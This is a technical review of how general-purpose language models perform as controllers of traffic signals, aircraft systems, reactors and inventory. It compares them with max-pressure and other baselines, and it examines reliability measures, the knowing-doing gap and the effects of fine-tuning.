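# General-purpose language models as controllers of traffic, power grids and other physical systems: failures without training, and what prompting and fine-tuning change

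## What a control task asks of a language model

In engineering, control means repeatedly adjusting a system so that it keeps doing what its operators want, as a thermostat does for a room or an autopilot does for an aircraft. The controller, which can be a program, a person or a trained model, reads the system's state, chooses an action, and then reads a new state that the action helped produce. Engineers call this a closed loop. It makes control harder than answering questions because an early mistake affects the next state the controller has to handle, and the controller then either corrects the mistake or makes it worse.

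Researchers have recently used general-purpose language models as controllers. Developers train these models on broad text, and often images, but not specifically for the system being controlled. The model receives a written description of the system's state and replies with the next action. Traffic signals are a good first example because a single intersection contains every part of the problem.

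### One intersection, one decision every 35 seconds

*LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a crossing of four roads. Each road has one incoming lane for through traffic and one for left turns, and right turns are always allowed. In each incoming lane, the controller counts the queued vehicles (those moving slower than a threshold speed) and the vehicles still approaching, sorted by distance. It then gives a green light to one of four phases, which are groups of lanes whose traffic does not cross: east-west through traffic, east-west left turns, north-south through traffic, or north-south left turns. The green light lasts thirty seconds, followed by three seconds of yellow and two seconds with every light red, and then the controller counts again.

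On real streets, the usual sensor is a wire loop under the pavement, which detects vehicles only at one fixed point (Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner, 2022, *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View*). Lai and colleagues worked in a simulator, CityFlow, which supplies the vehicle counts directly. Their controller can also run the signal phases in any order. Wang and colleagues note that a free order performs better in simulation but can confuse drivers, and that industry prefers fixed cycles because people can anticipate their turn.

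A language model can answer fast enough for this task. An intersection needs one decision every 35 seconds, and Lai and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took 8.6 seconds to produce one. Many signal controllers decide every second or every few seconds, and GPT-4 would be too slow for those.

Lai and colleagues write the whole arrangement in one line:

(Y, a) = π(Prompt(o, d_scene, d_task, d_know, A))

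Here o is the observation, the vehicle counts turned into text. The scene description d_scene gives the layout of the crossing, and d_task states the job, which is to name the signal that will most improve traffic in the next phase. d_know is added knowledge about how to do the job well, and A is the list of allowed actions, here the four phases. A program assembles all of this into a prompt. The policy π is the rule that turns the controller's input into an action, and here it is the language model itself. The model outputs Y, its written reasoning, and a, the chosen action, which must be in a fixed format so that a program can read it and switch the lights.

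In the example prompt that Lai and colleagues print, the choice of signal phase depends on d_know, the knowledge added to the prompt. Seven vehicles are queued to turn left from the north and south, five to go straight from the east and west, and two to go straight from the north and south. The last phase has no queue. If approaching vehicles are counted too, the first two phases tie at ten each, and north-south through traffic has nine. The instructions in d_know are to give most weight to long queues and to treat distant vehicles as not urgent, so the north-south left turn wins.

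### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Prompting means changing the text a model receives without changing the model. Control is zero-shot when the model has had no training on the task and its prompt contains no worked examples. A commonsense prompt, which adds a short rule of good practice such as the advice about queues, still counts as zero-shot under this definition.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. It is called domain fine-tuning when the new data or feedback come from the control task. Low-rank adaptation is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a set of small matrices whose product is added to them. This greatly reduces the number of trained values, and therefore the memory and computation needed for training.

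In reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a language model, a learner observes the state, tries an action and receives a reward, such as the negative of the queue length. Over many simulated hours, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward later. Most learned traffic-signal controllers before 2023 were small neural networks, each trained this way for one road network.

The weaknesses of trained controllers are a large part of why researchers turned to language models. A trained network gives no reasons for its choices, whereas a language model can write some down, and *DGLight* (2026) cites readable output and reasoning ability as the attractions for traffic control. Trained controllers also perform worse in conditions that differ from their training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a policy being well tuned only for the states it visited in training, when a real street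 will eventually produce others. In *SelectLight*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained two reinforcement-learning controllers at normal demand and ran them at twice that demand. Queueing delay was 67% and 26% higher than for the same methods trained at the doubled demand. General-purpose language models train on text that includes manuals, procedures and discussions of practice from many fields, so they might bring relevant knowledge to an intersection they have never controlled.

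That is a reason to try language models, but the argument has gaps. Trained controllers do not always transfer poorly. Luo and colleagues' own system, in which a conventional optimizer draws up signal plans and a learned policy only picks among them, lost under 10% in the same test even though it used no language model. Training text also contains few sensor readings, as Lai and colleagues concede. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) object most strongly, arguing that leading vision-language models give plausible numbers that are not based on the measurements they receive. They cite benchmarks on which such models scored 50 to 53% on basic motion problems. Those were question-and-answer tests of models from 2025 or earlier, and Lee and colleagues were arguing for a small specialized model of their own. It is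 still unclear whether knowledge of how people operate a system leads to correct actions on particular readings.

### What a model has to beat

Lai and colleagues compare their models with four kinds of controller: one that switches signal phases at random, one that follows a fixed timetable, one that uses a classical formula called max-pressure, and networks trained by reinforcement learning. Beating the random controller shows only that the model makes some use of its input. Beating the fixed timetable shows only a little more, because it ignores live traffic. Max-pressure is the first of the four that provides a meaningful comparison.

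The method comes from radio networks, where Tassiulas and Ephremides devised it in 1992 to schedule packets of data. Two research groups carried it over to traffic signals about twenty years later. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, set out the steps. For each movement from an incoming road l to an outgoing road m, the controller takes the queue x(l, m) and subtracts the queues waiting at the far end of road m, each weighted by the share r(m, p) of vehicles that continue from m to a further road p:

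w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) · x(m, p)

It multiplies each weight by the movement's saturation flow c(l, m), the rate at which vehicles can discharge on green, and adds up the results for the movements in each phase. It gives the green to the phase with the largest total.

Suppose the queues are those in the example prompt, the roads leading away to the east and west are backed up, and the roads leading north and south are clear. At the far end of each backed-up road, four vehicles wait to go straight and two to turn left. Half of the traffic goes straight and half turns left, so the amount to subtract is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. Saturation flow drops out of the comparison if it is the same for every movement.

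| Phase | Queued vehicles | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| North-south left turns | 4 + 3 = 7 | (4 − 3) + (3 − 3) = 1 |
| East-west through | 1 + 4 = 5 | (1 − 3) + (4 − 3) = −1 |
| North-south through | 2 + 0 = 2 | (2 − 0) + (0 − 0) = 2 |
| East-west left turns | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

Max-pressure serves the two vehicles heading straight on and leaves the seven waiting, because the seven would join a jam. A longest-queue-first rule would serve the seven vehicles instead. A language model using Lai and colleagues' prompt could not work out the max-pressure choice, however well it reasoned, because the prompt describes only the incoming lanes.

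The formula also has a guarantee that no language model has. If any control method could keep queues from growing without limit at a given level of demand, max-pressure will do so too. The proof shows that once queues are long enough, the sum of their squared lengths is expected to fall at the next step. Al Asif and colleagues state that this proof assumes roads can hold any number of vehicles, each turning movement has its own queue, turning shares never change, and a vehicle that leaves one queue joins the next at once. The first assumption fails on real roads, which can fill up and block the intersection behind them.

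A bounded queue can still be long. On the two simulated 28-intersection networks that Luo and colleagues tested, max-pressure gave the longest delays of seven methods. On one network, its average travel time was 314 seconds, compared with 300 for actuated control, an old technique that extends or ends a green light according to detector readings. Max-pressure updated every 15 seconds and actuated control every second, which may explain part of the difference. Beating max-pressure is therefore a fair test of a model, but it doesn't show that the model is the best controller available.

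On one data set from the Chinese city of Jinan, Lai and colleagues report average travel times of 598 seconds for random switching, 482 for fixed timing, 282 for max-pressure and 275 for the best trained network. Max-pressure, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic, achieves nearly all of the trained network's improvement over fixed timing. The choice of baseline therefore matters when reading later results, because a language model can beat fixed timing by a wide margin and still do no better than max-pressure.

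### Average scores, violations, worst cases and consistency

Traffic studies most often report three averages. Average travel time is the mean number of seconds that vehicles take from origin to destination. Average queue length is the mean number of vehicles standing in queues across the network, and average waiting time is the mean time that vehicles spend queuing at intersections. Lower is better for all three, but a controller can do better on one measure of efficiency and worse on another. In the comparison just described, max-pressure produced fewer stops per trip than actuated control but a longer travel time. The averages also depend on which vehicles are counted. Luo and colleagues count only completed trips, so a controller could improve its score by leaving the most delayed drivers stuck on the road when the simulation ends. For this reason, they also report the number of completed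 trips.

Even a well-made average leaves out three things an operator would want to know: how often the controller commits a safety violation (an action or state that breaks a hard limit), how bad the worst cases are, and how consistent the controller is, meaning whether the same situation gets the same result on a second attempt.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow these distinctions from aviation and nuclear engineering. They compute risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They leave risk out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Their consistency score averages (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task over repeated runs. If two controllers both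 succeed half the time, one that always succeeds on the same half of its tasks scores 1, while one with a 50% chance of success on every task scores 0. An operator can learn which tasks to give the first controller. Rabanser and colleagues found this kind of consistency to be low across 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, even with the deliberate randomness in the models' output switched off where the settings allowed it. Their tasks were web research and customer service, so the finding is only a warning for physical systems.

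A test in a simulated cockpit shows the measures coming apart in something closer to control. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, had 12 models work through aircraft emergencies, three times per task. Success required meeting every goal without a single safety violation on the way. Two of the models were almost level on success:

| Model | Successful runs | Runs without a violation | Tasks solved in all three runs |
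|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |

The first model broke a safety rule in 1 of its 219 runs and the second in 21 of its 219, but the second was more repeatable. Readers can't learn either fact from the first column.

The table counts violations but not their severity, so it doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the usual pattern for AI systems that act on their own as many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones, which a count doesn't distinguish. Lee and colleagues address this in their reactor simulations by reporting both the share of runs that end within 1% of the target power and the share that miss it by more than 10%.

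### Where a bad choice causes delay, and where it causes harm

At Lai and colleagues' intersection, the model cannot cause an obvious safety violation. No phase in the list A gives green to crossing streams, and the yellow and all-red seconds follow every green whatever the model writes. The worst available choice leaves people waiting. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) warns that control by a language model alone could lead to accidents at safety-critical intersections. With a looser set of actions it could, but here engineers had removed the dangerous options beforehand. Random switching would be just as safe from these violations, so a good travel time at such an intersection is evidence that the model is efficient, not that it would avoid dangerous options if they were available. The simulation also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists.

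In Yuan and colleagues' cockpit simulation, the model has no such list. It operates switches and valves while a human pilot flies. The software rejects commands in the wrong format but carries out any properly formatted command, even one that the aircraft's handbook forbids, and does not report the violation to the model. The violation still counts if the model later puts the switch back. The model also receives no handbook text, so it has to rely on the aviation knowledge it learned in training.

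Lee and colleagues point out that several different movements of a reactor's control rods can bring it to the same power, and that the safe movements form narrow, separate regions within the range of all possible movements. An action numerically close to a safe one, or halfway between two safe ones, may therefore be unsafe, whereas choosing the second-best phase at an intersection usually adds some seconds of delay.

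Engineers can build the protection back in. *GURU* (2026) describes a reactor control design in which a physics model tests every proposed movement and discards any that would break a limit on temperature or reactivity (a measure of how far the chain reaction is from balance). The accuracy of the learned model is reported separately from how often the complete system stays within its limits, because a controller that is very accurate on average can still propose a forbidden movement.

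## How untrained models perform at a traffic intersection

Lai and colleagues ran the first broad test of general-purpose models as traffic-signal controllers. They posted it in December 2023 and later revised it to add newer models. The test is now dated, since the strongest model in it is the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but several later studies reuse its traffic data, so their results can be compared with its results.

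The data are recorded traffic flows from a district of Jinan with 12 intersections and a district of Hangzhou with 16. Over one simulated hour, 6,295 vehicles enter the network in the Jinan 1 flow and 2,983 in Hangzhou 1. The model decides for each intersection separately. None of the models below was fine-tuned for traffic, and all received the commonsense prompt. The table gives average travel times in seconds. The number before B in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

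| Controller | Jinan 1 | Hangzhou 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 597.62 | 621.14 |
| Max-pressure | 281.58 | 325.33 |
| GPT-4 | 275.26 | 318.71 |
| Llama3-70B | 290.19 | 325.85 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 536.79 | 463.04 |
| Llama2-13B | 508.72 | 722.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 618.86 | 621.80 or 788.98 |
| Llama3-8B | 983.48 | 1136.17 |
| Llama2-7B | 1115.97 | 973.50 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 1306.46 | 1124.84 |

### The same prompt, very different results

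With no training for the job, GPT-4 had a shorter average travel time than max-pressure on all five flows in the test, by 0.4% to 3.4%. However, vehicles waited longer at intersections under GPT-4 on four of the five flows. On Jinan 2, the average wait was 47.6 seconds, compared with 38.3 for max-pressure. A rule that favours long queues could produce this, because the few vehicles in a short queue must wait until theirs becomes the longest. Lai and colleagues offer a similar explanation for long waits under some of the networks trained by reinforcement learning.

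The five small models, from Qwen2-0.5B to Llama2-13B, all did worse than random switching on Hangzhou 1. The size of the gap is unclear for Qwen2-7B because Lai and colleagues report two values for the same test, one 168 seconds worse than random and the other less than a second worse, which is effectively a tie. Random switching was not much worse on this flow than the ordinary fixed timetable, which took 616 seconds. On Jinan 1, Llama2-13B beat random switching by 89 seconds but was still far behind max-pressure.

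All of these models were given the advice about long queues in their prompts. A program could follow that advice by adding the two queues in each phase and picking the phase with the largest total. The small models' scores therefore show that a model won't necessarily apply a sound rule in its prompt. A later section compares prompts with and without the rule.

Model size explains part of the pattern. Llama3-70B came close to max-pressure, while travel times under Llama3-8B, a model of the same generation given the same prompt, were more than three times as long as under Llama3-70B. But Llama2-70B, which is the same size as Llama3-70B but one generation older, had a travel time of 353 seconds on Jinan 1, about a fifth longer than Llama3-70B's. ChatGPT-3.5, a widely used commercial product at the time, did worse than either 70B model.

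### One decision and the rule behind each answer

Lai and colleagues examine one failure in detail. The intersection is in the same state as in the example prompt from the previous section. Each phase comes first or joint first under some simple way of ranking them:

| Phase | Queued | Approaching | Ranking rule that selects it | Queued vehicles left at red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-south left turns | 7 | 3 | Longest queue | 7 |
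| East-west through | 5 | 5 | Most vehicles in total (tied with the row above) | 9 |
| North-south through | 2 | 7 | Most approaching vehicles | 12 |
| East-west left turns | 0 | 1 | Fewest vehicles | 14 |

The prompt calls for the first rule, but Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B both chose north-south through traffic. Llama2-13B's explanation was the high number of approaching vehicles, although five of the seven were in the farthest third of their lanes and so not urgent under the prompt's rule. The explanation also proposed letting northbound traffic go before southbound, which is impossible because this phase releases both at once. Llama2-70B's explanation was that the choice would clear a bottleneck in the through lanes, although more vehicles were queued in the east-west through lanes.

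ChatGPT-3.5 chose the east-west left turn, with the written reasoning that giving green to the phase with the fewest vehicles would improve traffic most. The choice is correct under that rule, so the model probably read the counts correctly but ranked the phases in reverse order. In the simulation, this choice would give a single distant vehicle thirty seconds of green while all 14 queued vehicles waited.

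In the previous section's worked example, max-pressure made the same choice as the Llama-2 models, so it might have been a good one on some days. But the models had no information about the roads ahead, so they couldn't have based their choice on traffic there. Their answers show a failure to follow the instructions, though one snapshot isn't enough to tell how often that happened or how much travel time it added.

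These wrong answers could only cause delay, since the models chose from a list of safe phases. Masri, Ashqar and Elhenawy (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Traffic Control Systems at Urban Intersections*, tested whether models could recognise conflicts themselves. They described each vehicle's lane, speed, distance and destination in words and asked whether any paths would conflict. Half of the test scenarios contained a conflict, so guessing would score about 50%. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6% with four vehicles and 50.8% with eight. It scored 61.9% on a mix of scenarios with two to eight vehicles, the best result in the study without fine-tuning. The models dated from 2024 and were answering questions rather than controlling traffic, but the scores are a good reason for engineers to draw up the list of safe phases themselves.

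### How a controller can do worse than random

A model given the vehicle counts can do worse than random switching, which ignores traffic, probably because random switching rarely leaves any phase red for long. If it picks among four phases independently, each phase gets a green about once every four decisions, or 140 seconds. The chance that a given phase stays red for 24 decisions in a row (14 minutes) is 0.75²⁴, or about one in a thousand.

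A model can easily neglect a phase for that long if its choices favour one set of lanes. Lai and colleagues ran the models with little or no sampling randomness, so a model would tend to repeat its choice whenever the counts looked similar. The same model also runs every intersection, so it would probably make the same kind of mistake at all of them, whereas random mistakes at neighbouring intersections are unrelated.

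Whether such a mistake corrects itself depends on the rule the model follows in practice. Under longest-queue-first, a neglected queue grows until it is the longest and gets a green. Under the rule ChatGPT-3.5 stated, which favors the phase with the fewest vehicles, a phase that has just had a green is nearly empty and so gets the next green too, while the other queues grow. ChatGPT-3.5 can't have followed that rule all the time, since its average travel time was better than random on both flows in the first table, but following it even some of the time would make travel times much longer.

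The published waiting times fit this account. On Jinan 1, Llama3-8B's average travel time was about 1.6 times that of random switching, but its average wait at an intersection was more than eight times as long (831 seconds against 99). On Hangzhou 1, ChatGPT-3.5 produced much shorter trips than random switching but twice the average wait. Such results would be expected if some lanes moved freely and others hardly moved. This is an inference, because Lai and colleagues do not report how often each model chose each phase. Full roads could also cause long waits by leaving vehicles with a green light but no space ahead of them.

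Unusable answers are another possible cause of the low scores. A small model may leave out the tag that marks its choice, invent a phase or never reach an answer. Lai and colleagues say that the Llama-2 models were poor at following instructions, but they don't report how many replies were unusable. *DGLight* sets a special reward for such replies during training, so they were at least expected. If the surrounding software falls back on a fixed phase whenever it can't read an answer, a model that often gets the format wrong will repeatedly hold the same lights green. The low scores may therefore reflect both bad traffic decisions and bad formatting, and the published averages don't separate the two.

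### Later models on the same traffic

*DGLight*, from April 2026, includes a new run of Llama3-8B without fine-tuning. It took 1,064 seconds on Jinan 1 and 1,091 on Hangzhou 1, close to the earlier results, and it did worse than random switching on all five flows. So the failure is repeatable, but this check is not fully independent, because the random and max-pressure scores in *DGLight* match Lai and colleagues' to the last digit, which suggests that the author copied them.

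In *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of general models on the same flows. Trips on Jinan 1 took 316 seconds with ChatGPT-3.5, compared with 537 in the test by Lai and colleagues. A different prompt or a later release of the model could account for the difference, so a model's score in one test may not hold in another. With Hunyuan-Lite, a lightweight model from Tencent, trips took 1,136 seconds, nearly twice as long as with random switching. Spark-Lite, another lightweight model, produced slightly shorter trips than random switching but more than three times the average wait. ChatGPT-3.5 had shown the same combination of shorter trips and longer waits in the earlier test.

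Two other studies add newer models. *CoLLMLight* (2025) lists models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 families under their ordinary names, so they presumably had no traffic training. *ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested general models as recent as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The next table shows Hangzhou 1 results from all four sources. Conditions vary between studies, so the last column compares each model with max-pressure in the same study.

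| Study | Untrained model | Travel time (s) | Max-pressure (s) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DGLight* | Llama3-8B | 1090.97 | 325.33 | +235% |
| Guo and colleagues | Hunyuan-Lite | 1266.47 | 325.33 | +289% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 313.22 | 325.33 | −3.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-671B | 312.09 | 325.33 | −4.1% |
| *CoLLMLight* | DeepSeek-R1-8B | 314.19 | 325.32 | −3.4% |
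| *CoLLMLight* | Qwen2.5-72B | 304.57 | 325.32 | −6.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 353.87 | 343.97 | +2.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 338.84 | 343.97 | −1.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 322.37 | 343.97 | −6.3% |

The better untrained models now beat max-pressure on this flow by about 4 to 6%, compared with 2% for GPT-4. Small models have improved more. Travel time under DeepSeek-R1-8B was less than a third of that under Llama3-8B, a model of the same size. *CoLLMLight* also reports wider margins on the much larger New York network of 196 intersections. On the first New York flow, travel time under DeepSeek-R1-32B was 1,011 seconds, 17% less than under max-pressure.

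Part of the improvement may come from the prompts. Zhao and colleagues add queues at neighbouring intersections and recent trends to the local counts, and they require the model to make several checks before it answers. It must check for congestion on the roads ahead, as max-pressure does, and whether any phase has gone too long without a green, which should help prevent the neglect described above. Their untrained models therefore had more help than GPT-4 did, and the scores don't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt.

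Zhao and colleagues also use a 15-second green instead of 30. With five seconds of yellow and all-red after each green, the lights spend 25% of the time changing, compared with 14% under the longer green. That may be why max-pressure is slower in their study. The Jinan 1 and Jinan 2 labels are probably swapped in their table for both max-pressure and the language models. The average queue should equal the average wait multiplied by the number of vehicles and divided by the 3,600 seconds of the simulation. In those rows, the results under Jinan 1 fit the 4,365 vehicles of Jinan 2, and the results under Jinan 2 fit Jinan 1. Comparisons between these models and max-pressure are still sound, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B all beat max-pressure on all five flows.

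In Guo and colleagues' test, four quite different models (GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1-671B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.0) finished within two seconds of one another on Jinan 1. If they were all applying much the same rule to the same vehicle counts, they would make mostly the same choices, and a more capable model would have little room to do better. This is another reason not to read too much into small differences among the top models. A short program that always serves the longest queue would be a useful comparison. None of the three studies (Lai and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues) lists one among its baselines, so it is hard to know whether a model's reasoning adds anything to the rule.

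The fixed green time also limits how well any controller can perform. Guo and colleagues' table includes DynamicLight, a network trained by reinforcement learning that chooses both which phase gets the green and how long it lasts. Its result on Jinan 1 was 239 seconds, about 36 seconds less than the best untrained language model's.

Results from other simulated roads are less consistent. *OracleTSC* (2026) reports 469 seconds for an untrained Qwen3-8B at a single intersection in CityFlow, and 188 seconds after fine-tuning. The untrained model therefore had much room for improvement there, even though Qwen3-8B came close to max-pressure with Zhao and colleagues' prompt.

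*CuraLight* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a different simulator, SUMO, with its own models of road networks in Jinan and Hangzhou. The intersections had different layouts, and the controller had to choose the length of each green as well as the phase. GPT-5-mini beat max-pressure on all five flows, by 5% to 25%, and so did Llama-4-Scout. No general model did worse than random switching. But on the first Jinan flow, the average trip took 326 seconds with Qwen3-32B and 199 with max-pressure. On the other two Jinan flows, Qwen3-32B beat max-pressure by 14% and 26%. One of its waiting times on the third flow is longer than the average trip, so that row of the results may contain a misprint. If the travel times are right, an operator who had tested the model only on the second and third flows would not have known that it would be 64% slower than max-pressure on the first.

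## Where the decision goes wrong between reading the state and acting

A long travel time shows that a model controlled traffic badly, but not where its decisions went wrong. To choose the next green light, a model has to read the vehicle counts, recall a rule such as longest-queue-first, compute the total queue for each phase, choose the phase with the largest total, and execute that choice by writing it in the required format. When the next counts arrive, it should verify that the queue has shrunk. A mistake at any of these six steps can leave the same vehicles waiting. When ChatGPT-3.5 chose the emptiest phase, for example, it probably ranked the phases incorrectly. In other systems, a model may fail to turn a phrase such as "heavy load" into a number, or a drone may drift while carrying out a sensible plan.

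The remedy depends on the stage at which the decision fails. An engineer can write a missing rule into the prompt, but that may not help a model that already wrote down the right answer and then did something else. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, but they also use the name for a different problem. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that describes an algorithm correctly but can't carry it out correctly. That is a computing error, and an ordinary program can run the algorithm instead. In the narrower sense, the model computes the right choice and then takes another, so more accurate arithmetic wouldn't fix the problem.

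### A slot-machine test of knowing and doing

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the narrower gap with a game called a multi-armed bandit. The model chooses among several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around a hidden average, and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. If it always presses the best button so far, it may never find a better one, but trying other buttons uses up presses.

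A standard rule called upper confidence bound, or UCB, gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the player learns more about a button, and it is infinite for a button the player has never tried.

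The example below shows three buttons after 11 presses. The rewards for green and blue come from a game that Schmied and colleagues print.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 |
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| Red | 0 | None yet | Infinite | Infinite |

Under the rule, the player presses red. If red then gave only 0.1 each time, red's score would fall below green's after three presses, and the player would go back to green.

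In the printed game, Google's Gemma2 27B wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores, but then declared that green had the highest score and pressed it. Schmied and colleagues call an action greedy when the model picks the best-scoring button it has already tried, though it should have tried a new one first. The model also miscalculated the scores, giving green 1.47 and blue 1.17, but the test doesn't penalize that because it counts the reasoning as correct if the button with the highest computed score also has the highest true score.

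The prompt asked the model to write out the rule, compute the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, or 3,200 decisions, the reasoning was correct 87% of the time. After correct reasoning, the model took the greedy action 58% of the time and the optimal one only 21%. The paper's introduction instead gives 64% for greedy actions, and its appendix gives 89% for correct reasoning. The 58% and 21% may also be shares of all decisions, in which case the model acted optimally after 24% of its correct calculations.

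This gap is large, but a greedy error can, by definition, happen only while at least one button is untried. In those cases the reasoning is easy to get right, because the model only has to write "infinite" next to an untried button. The result therefore mostly shows that the model tends not to try new options. In support of this reading, Gemma2 27B came close to the performance of UCB when Schmied and colleagues had it try every button once at the start.

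That reluctance may matter less in physical control, where operators rarely want a controller to experiment with unfamiliar actions on a running reactor. Ignoring a correct calculation would still be a serious fault, but the slot-machine result doesn't show how often a model would do so when every option is familiar.

### What fine-tuning changed

Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models, Gemma2 2B and 9B, with reinforcement learning on the rewards the models earned in many such games. They deducted five points for any reply with no readable action. After 30,000 updates, both models had lower regret, which is the reward lost compared with always pressing the best button.

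Training also made the 2B model explore more. In games with ten buttons, it tried about 40% of them before training and about half afterwards. An extra point for each new button raised that to 70%. Training also reduced the model's habit of copying whichever action appeared most often in the prompt, even when another had paid better. When the prompt repeated an action up to ten times, training cut the share of copied actions from 70% to 35%, but copying remained common after many repetitions. A small model whose prompt lists its recent control actions could similarly get stuck repeating the most frequent one.

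Imitation fine-tuning worked better. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model on 32,000 games played with the UCB rule, and its regret came close to UCB's. An engineer could just run UCB here, since it is a few lines of code. Imitation is more useful when the algorithm being imitated is too slow or takes too much computation to run for every decision.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap on the untrained 27B model, but for the two fine-tuned models they report results on regret, exploration and copying.

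Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a before-and-after comparison in *PaperGuide*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to draft a plan before acting when answering questions about scientific papers, then gave it a three-button version of the slot-machine test.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Action correct, after correct reasoning | 41.6% | 50.3% |
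| Both correct, as a share of all decisions | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The knowing-doing gap narrowed, even though the training task had nothing to do with slot machines. But this model had a bigger problem with its reasoning, which was wrong more than 80% of the time. Guessing at random among three buttons would be wrong only two-thirds of the time. Many of the model's replies may have contained no usable scores.

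### Separating a misread situation from a bad response

Many controllers have to infer the state of a system from noisy signals. When such a controller performs badly, it may have misread the state, or it may have read it correctly and responded badly. Deb and Krishnan (2026) argue in *STOCKTAKE* that earlier evidence did not separate these two failures, because it came from single decisions with a known right answer or from comparisons with a reference policy that could see information hidden from the model. Such a policy may outperform the model only because it has that extra information.

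In their own task, the model manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. This is a supply chain rather than a machine, but it is also a closed loop with long delays. Each week the model reads a report, places an order and writes down its reasons. Sea freight starts at about $4 a unit and takes three weeks or more, air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Six conditions are hidden: demand, supplier reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The simulator fixes all the hidden events in advance, so every controller faces the same ones.

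The reference policy receives the same weekly reports as the model. For each hidden condition, it keeps a probability for every possible state and updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule when a new report arrives. It then samples about 200 possible futures, tests a short list of orders and other measures against all of them, and chooses the cheapest. Deb and Krishnan disclose that the policy has one advantage over the model. It is given the exact probabilities that generate the events, while the model's prompt describes them only in words.

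A simple ordering rule sets the lower reference point. Every week it tops up the stock on hand and in transit to about 93 units and ignores all the warning signals. A model's skill score is the share of the cost difference between the two reference policies that it recovers:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of Bayesian policy)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill score is therefore (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26. A score of 0 means the model cost as much as the simple rule, and a negative score means it cost more.

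Deb and Krishnan ran four models on 50 sets of events. Another language model read the models' written reasons and recorded which hidden problems they had named.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Mean delay (weeks) | Mean skill | Runs cheaper than simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
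| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models were about equally good at noticing trouble, but their costs differed widely. The two models with negative scores noticed problems slightly sooner than the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's mean score is somewhat misleading because a few runs with very high costs pulled it down. Its median score was 0.15, and it beat the simple rule in more than half of its runs.

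The costly responses included both doing too little and doing too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested and cut back its orders. Later, with no stock left, it decided against ordering more because 104 units were already in transit, although they were stuck behind the congestion it had reported. It ended four weeks in a row with no stock, which cost $660 to $823 each week. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It fixed its freight price for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. Its skill score for that run was −1.45.

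Deb and Krishnan call this a knowing-doing gap, but a model can name a problem without knowing the right response. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly counted the delayed units as available stock, which is closer to a computing error. It never wrote down the correct order and then placed a different one. GPT-5.4 comes closer to the narrow definition, since it often named rising freight prices but never used the option to fix its price. However, fixing a price that had already risen may not have been worthwhile. The experiment shows that noticing hidden problems was not the main difficulty, but not which of the later stages failed.

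Deb and Krishnan also report that stock ran out in 24% to 34% of the weeks when a model had correctly named a problem, but this is a poor measure of failure to act. All four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had named the problem than when they had missed it, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. An order placed by sea also can't help for at least three weeks. For these reasons, Deb and Krishnan decline to rank the models on this measure.

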